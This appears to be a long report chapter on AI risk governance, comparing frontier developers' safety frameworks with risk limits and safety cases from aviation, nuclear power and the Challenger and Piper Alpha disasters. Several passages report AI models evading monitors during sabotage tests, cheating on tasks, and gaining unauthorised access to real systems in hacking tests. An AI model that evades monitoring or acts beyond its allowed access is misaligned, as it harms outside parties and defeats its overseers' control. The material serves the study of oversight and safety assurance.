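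Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission that when he was asked to quantify this concern, he could say only that the conditions were "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 24°C. A NASA manager said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Thiokol's staff then conferred privately for half an hour. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, and according to Boisjoly, nobody outside management spoke in favour of it. A senior manager asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. Lund later explained that the company normally had to prove that it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried to prove that the motor would fail and could not. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

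The engineers already had data that could have supported their unease. The Presidential Commission printed two graphs of ring damage against temperature. The first includes only flights with damage, which occurred in both cold and warm weather, so temperature seems not to matter. The second adds the undamaged flights. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, the four coldest all had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven damaged flights was about 1 in 250. The engineers could not have predicted from this count what would happen at −3°C, but they could have used it to answer the claim that temperature was irrelevant.

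Managers and engineers also disagreed about the shuttle as a whole. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The engineers did not all agree with each other, as Feynman's figures for a failure of the main engines show:

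| Source of estimate | Chance per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at the engines' manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

By the time the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If management's figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. NASA officials had defended their optimism by contrasting numerical probabilities with "engineering judgment", so appealing to judgement in general would not have settled the matter.

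In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had become used to the damage, and that managers had not knowingly broken the rules to meet a schedule. Each time damage appeared, they studied it, found a reason to accept it and flew again. They then treated the safe return as evidence that they could accept slightly more damage next time. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". On the evening before the launch, NASA's habit of demanding numbers also worked against the engineers, because a well-founded worry without a calculation did not count as a proper technical argument.

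Boisjoly's warning was right, and it came from handling the damaged parts. He recognised the danger from experience when the cold took the launch outside the range he knew. But within that range, experience had helped make the faulty joint seem somewhat tolerable to him too. Tests had persuaded him that the backup ring would probably hold in the first moments after ignition, and he told the Commission that this was his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

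### What staff at AI companies can judge

Staff at frontier developers build tacit knowledge by training models, reading their outputs and using them every day. An engineer may sense that a model's explanation of a failed task is evasive before any test measures evasiveness. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with opposite views of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition deserves trust where the environment has regular patterns and people get enough feedback to learn them. AI staff get quick feedback on whether a model can fix a software bug, but almost none on whether it would help a stranger make a pathogen or sabotage its developer's work when the stakes were real.

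Companies nevertheless use staff opinion in their published safety assessments, partly because models have become too capable for the tests. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had reached the ceiling of most of its automated tests of autonomous research ability. To judge whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought it could become a drop-in replacement within three months, even with better supporting tools. These employees probably knew the model's weaknesses better than any outsider, but they all worked for a company with an interest in the result, so their answers carry less weight than 16 independent ones.

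Even people with immediate feedback can misjudge an AI system. In 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks and chose at random, for each task, whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to check staff surveys against observed work.

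Staff also have little time to get to know any one model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. One aviation expert whom Hayes and Skogstad interviewed described manufacturers spending five years researching, testing and qualifying a component, then leaving it alone unless something went badly wrong. The expert worried that AI suppliers would release new versions before anyone had assessed the last one in real life.

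A popular model may be used more in those ten weeks than Concorde was in 27 years, but the developer gains experience from that use only if it learns what happened. Investigators hear about every airliner crash, whereas a developer may never hear that a model gave someone dangerous help. Staff who have watched several models in succession will recognise some recurring faults, but they must judge whether the next model is similar enough for that knowledge to apply, and they have no blueprints to compare.

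### Recording judgement and checking it

Safety staff can put their disagreement in writing before a decision, but the Challenger case shows that this alone is not enough. Ray's memos went unanswered, and Thiokol's original written advice never reached the officials who made the final decision. A useful rule would require objections to go directly to the person who decides, and require that person to answer in writing before work proceeds. Objectors should describe the observation behind their worry and the evidence that would remove it, even if they can't put a number on the risk. Kroll and colleagues also want organisations to reward "curmudgeons", people who are critical by temperament.

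Laboratory evidence that disagreement improves group decisions is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of encouraging it. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave members of small groups different information about job candidates. Groups whose members disagreed at the start chose the best candidate more often than groups that agreed on a wrong one, even when nobody had initially favoured the best candidate. The disagreement led them to discuss the information more thoroughly. These were short exercises, and participants did not face the career risks of opposing a launch.

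Asking people for estimates before a discussion keeps them from copying the most senior person in the room. In the memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes asking three NASA engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that an engine failure would cut short a flight. Their answers revealed a disagreement that had stayed hidden through years of review meetings. The engineers put the chance at about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that it could not be quantified, then gave 1 in 100,000 when questioned.

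Experiments also support this practice. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions and let some of them see other people's answers. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students grew more confident. Other experiments have found that exchanging estimates improves the average when no single person dominates. The sensible approach is to collect private estimates both before and after the discussion, as SaferAI did with its cybersecurity specialists, and both sets are worth keeping.

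Predictions can also receive a score once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose one engineer gives a 20% chance that outside testers will get past a new safety filter within a week, and another gives 70%. If the testers succeed, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.09, and lower is better. One prediction proves little, but after fifty a manager has some idea whose estimates to trust. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' scores by 6% to 11% in tournaments on world events.

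Scores cannot show who is good at estimating the risk of catastrophes. It takes hundreds of outcomes to detect even that someone has estimated a risk at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100, and skill at predicting next month's test results may not carry over to events that have never happened. Writing predictions down still makes it harder to change the standard unnoticed. Before each shuttle flight, Thiokol's engineers could have recorded the deepest O-ring erosion they expected and what they would do if they found more. An AI developer can likewise record how often it expects a new model to cheat on its tasks and what it will do if the model cheats more. Staff may still find a good reason to accept a higher rate than anyone predicted, but they will have to record that reason alongside their original, lower prediction.

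## Deciding how much risk is tolerable

Estimates, tests and expert warnings can show how dangerous a system is, but somebody still has to decide how much danger is too much. The space shuttle's managers decided this flight by flight, and accepted a little more O-ring damage each time. Other industries try to set the limit in advance, and they seldom leave the choice to the company that wants to go ahead. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk after weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Developers must then show that their products are safe enough.

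### Limits written as probabilities

Aviation regulators set stricter limits for worse failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) allows a failure that significantly reduces safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a few people on board once in ten million hours, and one that could destroy the aircraft once in a billion. The FAA calls that last frequency "extremely improbable", meaning that engineers do not expect the failure to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type.

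The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, based its safety goals on the risks people already live with. Under the goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. Americans had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the added risk should be no more than about 5 in 10 million a year. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to cancer deaths, which gives a limit of about 2 in a million. These risks are too small to observe at a single plant, so the NRC mostly uses substitute measures, such as its benchmark for core damage.

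Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), sorted a person's yearly risk of death into three bands:

- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, the risk is unacceptable except in extraordinary circumstances.
- Below 1 in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

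The ALARP duty goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. It requires an operator to add a safeguard unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 20 neighbours, and a new barrier would prevent it for 25 years. The barrier would save half a life on average, worth £1 million if the regulator values a life at £2 million. British nuclear inspectors have started from a cost limit of about two times the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. If the limit is ten times, the plant must buy the barrier at £3 million but may refuse it at £12 million. An operator that already meets the upper limit on risk must still keep looking for safeguards that pass this test.

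Limits on individual risk work badly for dangers spread across the world. Suppose AI had a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing a million people, chosen at random from eight billion. Each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 800,000, barely above the HSE's broadly acceptable level, but the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. Regulators who worry about disasters therefore also limit societal risk, the chance that one event kills many people. They draw this limit as a line on an F-N graph, which shows Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the damage. A site's curve has to stay below the line.

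| Deaths in one event | Hong Kong's yearly limit per site | The Netherlands' traditional guide value per site |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

In Hong Kong, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, until the limit drops abruptly to 1 in a billion for anything above 1,000 deaths. The Dutch limit requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer, on the view that a thousand deaths at once are worse than a thousand separate deaths. The drawback of a steep limit is that a regulator who follows it will spend more to prevent one expected death in a disaster than one in an ordinary accident.

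### Rules that need no probability

Regulators also impose deterministic rules, which a design must satisfy however unlikely the fault is. Since 2024, the American rule for airliner systems has required that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure. If a single crack could be fatal, the manufacturer would have to change the design even if it calculated that such a crack would occur only once in ten billion hours. An airliner must also be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off.

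Touzet and colleagues compared five industries and found that all combine probabilities with deterministic rules. Nuclear engineers estimate the frequency of thousands of accident sequences, but must also show that the core survives a major pipe break while the most important piece of safety equipment is not working. Banks limit their probable losses, and regulators then test them against a fixed scenario of severe recession. Cybersecurity teams rank software flaws by severity alone, while their insurers simulate financial losses.

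The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines watertight and able to recover from flooding, relies least on probabilities. Its certifiers accept only verifiable evidence, such as measurements or material tests, so they reject probabilistic risk assessments. Navy engineers still use probabilities for new hazards that have no verified evidence yet, such as lithium-ion battery fires.

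An inspector can check a deterministic rule without trusting anyone's estimate, but the rule protects only against the faults on its list. The aviation industry had planned carefully for a Boeing 747 losing one engine, but volcanic ash stopped all four on one flight. Touzet and colleagues think the probability of the worst AI harms must be zero, so they want deterministic guarantees against them. They accept that nobody can give such guarantees for today's models, because the list of possible behaviours is too long and a model may find ways round a rule. They therefore call for research into AI that developers can prove safe. Even a proof would cover only the properties that somebody had thought to specify, so it could not guarantee a probability of zero.

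Developers can apply such rules more easily to the equipment around a model than to the model itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new network controls for its research computers, designed so that one compromised program or service would not by itself open a path to the internet. This design applies aviation's single-failure rule to a computer network, and testers can check it by breaking into one service at a time.

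### Why AI developers use capability thresholds

All the numerical limits above are risk thresholds, which state a probability of a given harm. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a science graduate make a biological weapon.

Developers can test a model's abilities within weeks, but the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well others defend themselves, none of which the developer controls. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend setting thresholds for both risk and capability. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which abilities would raise the risk above that level, and base most of its decisions on those abilities.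 If a company skips the first step, its capability threshold still implies some tolerable level of risk, but outsiders cannot see what that level is.

Capability thresholds can also become hard to apply. After surveying staff, Anthropic (2026) ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like.

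### What the three leading developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers four thresholds. The first is for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second is for models that could replace the rare experts able to design new ones. The third covers models with enough access and skill to sabotage important work. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic would consider this threshold reached if AI could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress and seemed likely to speed it up further.

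For each threshold, the policy states what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It does promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which must assess the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

This is a retreat from the company's earlier position. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy tied each level of ability to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not provide them. It now commits to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors can make that case and Anthropic has not matched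 their safeguards. Otherwise it "would strongly consider" a pause. The company argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That could well be true, but the new policy makes the tolerable level of risk depend on how competitors behave.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. Models with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and they need sufficient safeguards before release. Models with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes, so they need sufficient safeguards during development as well.

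OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. That summer, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 7 August it concluded that another model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance, which would make it Critical. The company tightened its controls and delayed parts of Astra's development. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had confirmed the Critical rating and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model on 3 September.

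The framework changed what OpenAI did, at considerable cost, but it puts no number on "sufficiently". In tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, and OpenAI had further safeguards in place. Readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was enough, because OpenAI had published no pass mark. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 document, had objected that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

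Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Before a model at one of these levels goes on general release, a company body has to accept the argument that it is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) credits the company with matching security levels to capability levels and giving reasons for each match. But Google DeepMind only recommends those security levels and does not commit to them. It also sets no acceptance criteria for models that might pursue hidden aims, because it considers the capability levels for that risk exploratory.

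### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

A limit on risk needs both a severity and a probability, and none of the twelve companies stated how likely a severe harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI used more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for misuse. No company set a measurable pass mark for its safeguards against misuse, such as a 1% success rate for attempts to get round them. xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds,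 its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version left them out.

The scores are based on published documents, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, and one that breaks its promises can still score well. SaferAI based the criteria on its own proposal for managing AI risk, and it helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026. The finding that probabilities are missing is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check the documents for them.

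### Twenty models and one budget

An invented example shows what a risk threshold for AI would demand. A government decides that the yearly chance of an AI event killing more than 1,000 people must not exceed 1 in 10,000. Twenty models are in public use, and each gets an equal share:

1/10,000 ÷ 20 = 1/200,000, or 5 in a million per model per year

Existing limits differ so much that they give little help in judging whether this is strict. The HSE considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at one site intolerable if its chance is greater than 1 in 5,000 a year. If that limit falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, it reaches 10 in a million a year at 1,000 deaths. Each model's share would then be half of what a British factory is allowed. It is also 5,000 times what the Dutch or Hong Kong lines would allow.

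No service record could show compliance. By the 3/n rule, it would take 600,000 model-years without such an event, or 30,000 years with all twenty models running. A developer would have to break the risk into steps and might claim, for one model:

- Ten capable people a year seriously try to use it for a mass killing.
- The safeguards fail against 1 attempt in 100.
- The model's help turns 1 in 20,000 of those failures into a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened.

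The product of these figures is exactly 5 in a million. The developer can support the second figure with 300 independent, realistic attacks that all fail. The other two are expert judgements. If the last figure is really 1 in 2,000, the model's risk is ten times its budget, and no test of the safeguards will reveal it. The whole argument may also be wrong, as Ord and colleagues warn. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of catastrophe if there is one, would contribute a risk of 10 in a million a year, twice the model's share.

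Evidence that the industry had exceeded its risk limit would be much easier to get than evidence that it had stayed within it. A single catastrophic failure within ten years would be strong evidence of a breach, because an industry that kept to the limit would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of one in that time. Ten years without a failure would be very weak evidence that the industry had kept to the limit.

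One advantage of fixed shares is that they would hold each developer responsible for what people do with its model, even if those people could have used another. If attackers can choose among twenty similar models, each developer can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger, because withdrawing it would leave nineteen others. All twenty could make this claim while the total danger stayed the same. Anthropic allows itself such "marginal risk" arguments, but if one plays a major role in a decision to proceed, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

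### Who may accept the risk, and for what benefit

The HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for workers as for the public, partly because workers have some choice and get paid. Most people whom an AI catastrophe could kill would have had no say in whether to take the risk. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether the risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found almost no evidence that any developer sought outside guidance on how much risk to tolerate.

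Developers can reply that they know their models best, that somebody has to decide, and that governments also impose risks on people who object, for instance by licensing reactors. But voters can remove a government, and a regulator does not earn money from the reactors it licenses. No national government represents foreigners, so even a limit set by law would leave many of the people at risk unrepresented. Anthropic itself thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. The main disagreement is therefore about what companies should be allowed to do until such bodies exist.

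The choice is usually between releasing a model now and releasing it later with better safeguards, but developers tend to count the benefits of AI as a whole, which complicates the decision. Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year, so that a three-month delay would lead to 250 deaths. The delay would allow the developer to build a filter that cuts the yearly chance of an event killing a million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over the following year, the filter would save 900 lives in expectation, so waiting is clearly better. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the filter would save only 90, and waiting would lead to more deaths over that year than it prevented. The decision therefore depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure, and a company that would earn money during those three months is poorly placed to choose the estimate.

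### Unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, think the frameworks hide this problem. Writing for themselves rather than the institute, they reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025). They objected that developers treat a model that passes a test as lacking the ability tested for, although a test can only show the minimum a model can do. They also objected that developers guard against the dangers they have listed without allowing for any they have missed. None of the five frameworks stated what risk would remain after safeguards. The three researchers want each company to publish its risk estimates, including one for dangers nobody has thought of, so that others can criticise them.

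Developers have since answered part of this criticism. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess the absolute risk that remains. But neither company's policy commits it to a maximum probability, so the main criticism still applies.

A harder objection is that a numerical estimate can also be overconfident. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as an example of an organisation that publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure, yet its managers' estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle was far too low. A company under commercial pressure could produce a similar figure for AI, and the SUBSAFE certifiers would refuse to look at it. However, Feynman could show that the managers' figure was absurd only because they had given one, and it is harder to refute a developer that merely calls its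 safeguards sufficient.

A limit that nobody can verify can still be useful if it leads to requirements that people can check. Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule pushes designers towards backup systems long before any aircraft has flown enough hours to confirm the figure. In the invented example, the developer used the budget to set a pass mark of 1 failure in 100 for its safeguards, which outside testers could check before release. They could not check the 1-in-20,000 figure, so the regulator would have to decide how far to trust it, and could set a stricter pass mark to allow for error.

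## Making and challenging the argument that a system is safe

A regulator needs to see the reasoning behind a risk estimate such as 1 in 20,000, because the number alone doesn't show the mix of calculations, test results, design rules and expert judgement it is usually based on. In several industries, the people responsible for a system must therefore write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

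Suppose a factory claims that a pressure tank will not burst. Its evidence is a certificate showing that a relief valve opened at the right pressure in a test. The argument linking this evidence to the claim is that the valve will also open in use, which will keep the pressure below what the tank can bear. With the argument spelled out, a reviewer can question each step. The valve may have rusted since the test, or a chemical reaction might raise the pressure faster than the valve can release it. Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters, because either could defeat the argument even though the certificate is genuine.

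### From British reactors to the North Sea

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases suit goal-setting regulation, in which the regulator states the result it wants and each operator shows how its own plant will achieve it.

The offshore oil industry followed after a disaster. On 6 July 1988, maintenance workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and covered the opening with a metal plate. The evening crew did not know the valve was missing. When the second pump stopped, they started the first, and gas leaked past the plate and exploded. The explosion wrecked the control room. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

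Piper Alpha had a written permit system that should have alerted the evening crew to the valve, but staff had stopped following it properly. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case for each installation, and the government made this a legal requirement in 1992. An operator who has to explain how the crew would survive a large fire must consider what happens if the control room is destroyed first. Offshore companies made many other changes after the disaster, so it is impossible to tell from their later safety record how much the safety cases contributed.

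### Eight steps, and where AI makes them hard

A safety case comes at the end of a long process. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide that process into eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, using aircraft systems such as autopilots as their example. Both have worked on critical software for decades and were among the first to propose structured safety cases.

| Step | For an autopilot | For a general-purpose AI model |
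|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | Aircraft, weather, sensors, trained pilots | Hard: the developer does not know where customers will use the model |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold altitude within a set range | Hard: nobody has a full list of its tasks |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | Hard: the hazards depend on the use |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Hard: a homework helper and a chemical plant need different limits |
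| 5. Validate those requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard, including any that the safeguards add | Hard: there is no settled list of hazards to check against |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | Write down the control rules | Hard: training produces the behaviour, and nobody writes the rules |
| 7. Build it and verify it | Check the code against the specification | Hard: there is no detailed specification to check against |
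| 8. Make the safety case | Argue that the earlier steps are sufficient | Any gap in the earlier steps weakens the argument |

Steps 1 to 5 are hard because the model is general, and steps 6 and 7 are hard because it is learned. The first five are easier when the use is narrower. A company that builds a tool for taking medical notes can describe the tool's users and hazards, even though the developer of the underlying model could not. Bloomfield and Rushby want such companies to do this, and model developers to go through the steps for some representative uses.

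Limiting what a learned model is used for does not reveal how it works, so one recommendation is to add guards, which are simpler components that engineers can verify and that check the system while it runs. Protection systems in nuclear plants similarly monitor a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and need no detailed model of the core. Guards work best where a simple instrument can detect when a system reaches the limit of safe operation. For example, a guard can easily stop an AI controller from running a pump too fast, but no instrument can measure whether a paragraph of biology would help someone make a weapon.

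"Guaranteed safe AI" is a research programme that aims for mathematical guarantees by giving an AI system a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby call it an exception to the weak assurance they see elsewhere, but object that it covers only steps 1, 4 and 7. It leaves out hazard analysis and requirements validation, which in their experience go wrong most often.

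### Aircraft that did what their designers asked

The history of aviation supports that objection. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the implementation, although verification relies mostly on plain code review, analysis and testing. They trace every failure to the validation of requirements, and often to the steps before it. In other words, the engineers correctly implemented a flawed specification. "Every" may be too strong, since an investigator can describe many software faults as missing requirements, but Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the Boeing 737 MAX, is a clear one.

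The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing's new automatic system, MCAS, moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

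Boeing's engineers considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake in normal flight. They rated this "major", a category that aviation regulators allow about once in 100,000 flight hours, because they assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested false activations in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that would cause them. A failed sensor also sets off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the pilots in the accidents had to deal with several problems at once, which the simulator pilots had not faced.

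In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight led the plane's MCAS software to push the nose down more than 20 times, and 189 people died. An Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March killed another 157. In both cases the software responded as specified to a false reading, so further checks of the code against its specification would have passed. If Boeing had rated the hazard catastrophic, it would have needed a design that no single fault could defeat. The eventual repair changed the specification so that MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once per event.

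### A specimen safety case

An invented AI deployment shows how a safety case fits together. A hospital group wants an AI agent to look for security weaknesses, and sets it to work for two weeks on an exact copy of the hospital network. The agent runs without the usual safeguards against hacking, because hacking is its task. The group's main claim is that the agent will not break into any computer outside the copy. It supports this with three smaller claims:

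- The agent cannot reach outside computers. The network diagram shows no connection to the internet.
- The agent would not attack outside computers if it could reach them. Its instructions confine it to the copy, and it stayed inside similar copies in 200 earlier runs.
- Staff would stop an attack in time. A program scans the agent's logs for attacks, and in a drill an engineer shut the agent down within five minutes of an alarm.

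Harm seems to require all three claims to be false. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being false, the authors might multiply the chances and report a risk of 1 in a million.

### The reviewer's attack

A reviewer might begin with the network diagram, which shows only what the engineers meant to build. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the claim that evidence directly measures ("the diagram shows no connection") from the claim the safety argument depends on ("the agent cannot get out"). The hospital could close much of that gap by trying to open outside sites from the agent's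 machine before every run.

The 200 earlier runs look like stronger evidence. By the 3/n rule, they seem to limit the rate of attacks on outsiders to 1.5%. But Bloomfield and Rushby would also ask how well the evidence fits the opposite claim. The reviewer can answer with a ratio:

P(200 clean runs | the agent would leave outsiders alone) ÷ P(200 clean runs | it would attack them)

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. The model could not reach anything outside in those runs, so both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and the runs should not change anyone's opinion. UK AISI's July test of Claude Mythos 5 provides better evidence because the model had real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations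 in 9 of 43 runs.

The reviewer would then ask which logs the program scans. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed other transcripts in which Claude also had access, and staff did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. If the hospital's program also skips runs that staff believe to be offline, it will skip every run in this test.

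All three claims therefore depend on the belief that the copy is offline. If one wrong setting puts it online, the barrier is gone and nobody is scanning the logs. The agent may also mistake a real clinic for part of the exercise, because its instructions describe everything it can see as a copy. The risk could then be close to 1 in 100, the chance of the wrong setting, rather than 1 in a million, because the safeguards would fail together, as they did at Fukushima.

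The main claim is also flawed because, like the requirement in the 737 MAX case, it leaves out a hazard. An exact copy of the network contains real patient records, which will appear in the agent's logs and perhaps reach the agent's supplier. Proof that the agent never broke into an outside computer would not rule out a leak of those records.

To repair the case, the hospital could fill the copy with invented patients and tell the agent that outside addresses are real. It could also run the test on machines with no physical link to any other network. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments like the second, which show that the harm is physically impossible, where they are available. Their example is the fear that a civil reactor might explode like an atomic bomb. The core contains too little fissile material for that, which is more convincing than a calculation that a meltdown would be unlikely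 to bring the material together in the wrong way. Whoever writes the safety case must then refute each remaining doubt or record it as an accepted risk.

### Nimrod

The Ministry of Defence and its contractors finished a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2005, and nobody challenged it in this way. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct.

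*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, presented its work as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Thirty years of flying is good evidence about common faults, but a small fleet cannot fly enough hours to rule out a rare fire. The duct and the refuelling equipment had been close together since the 1980s, so an author looking for reasons to ground the aircraft could have found one.

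Feakins and colleagues call safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". The format encourages this because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will naturally collect supporting evidence. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson adds that such arguments often omit important dangers, and that evaluators may not notice what is missing.

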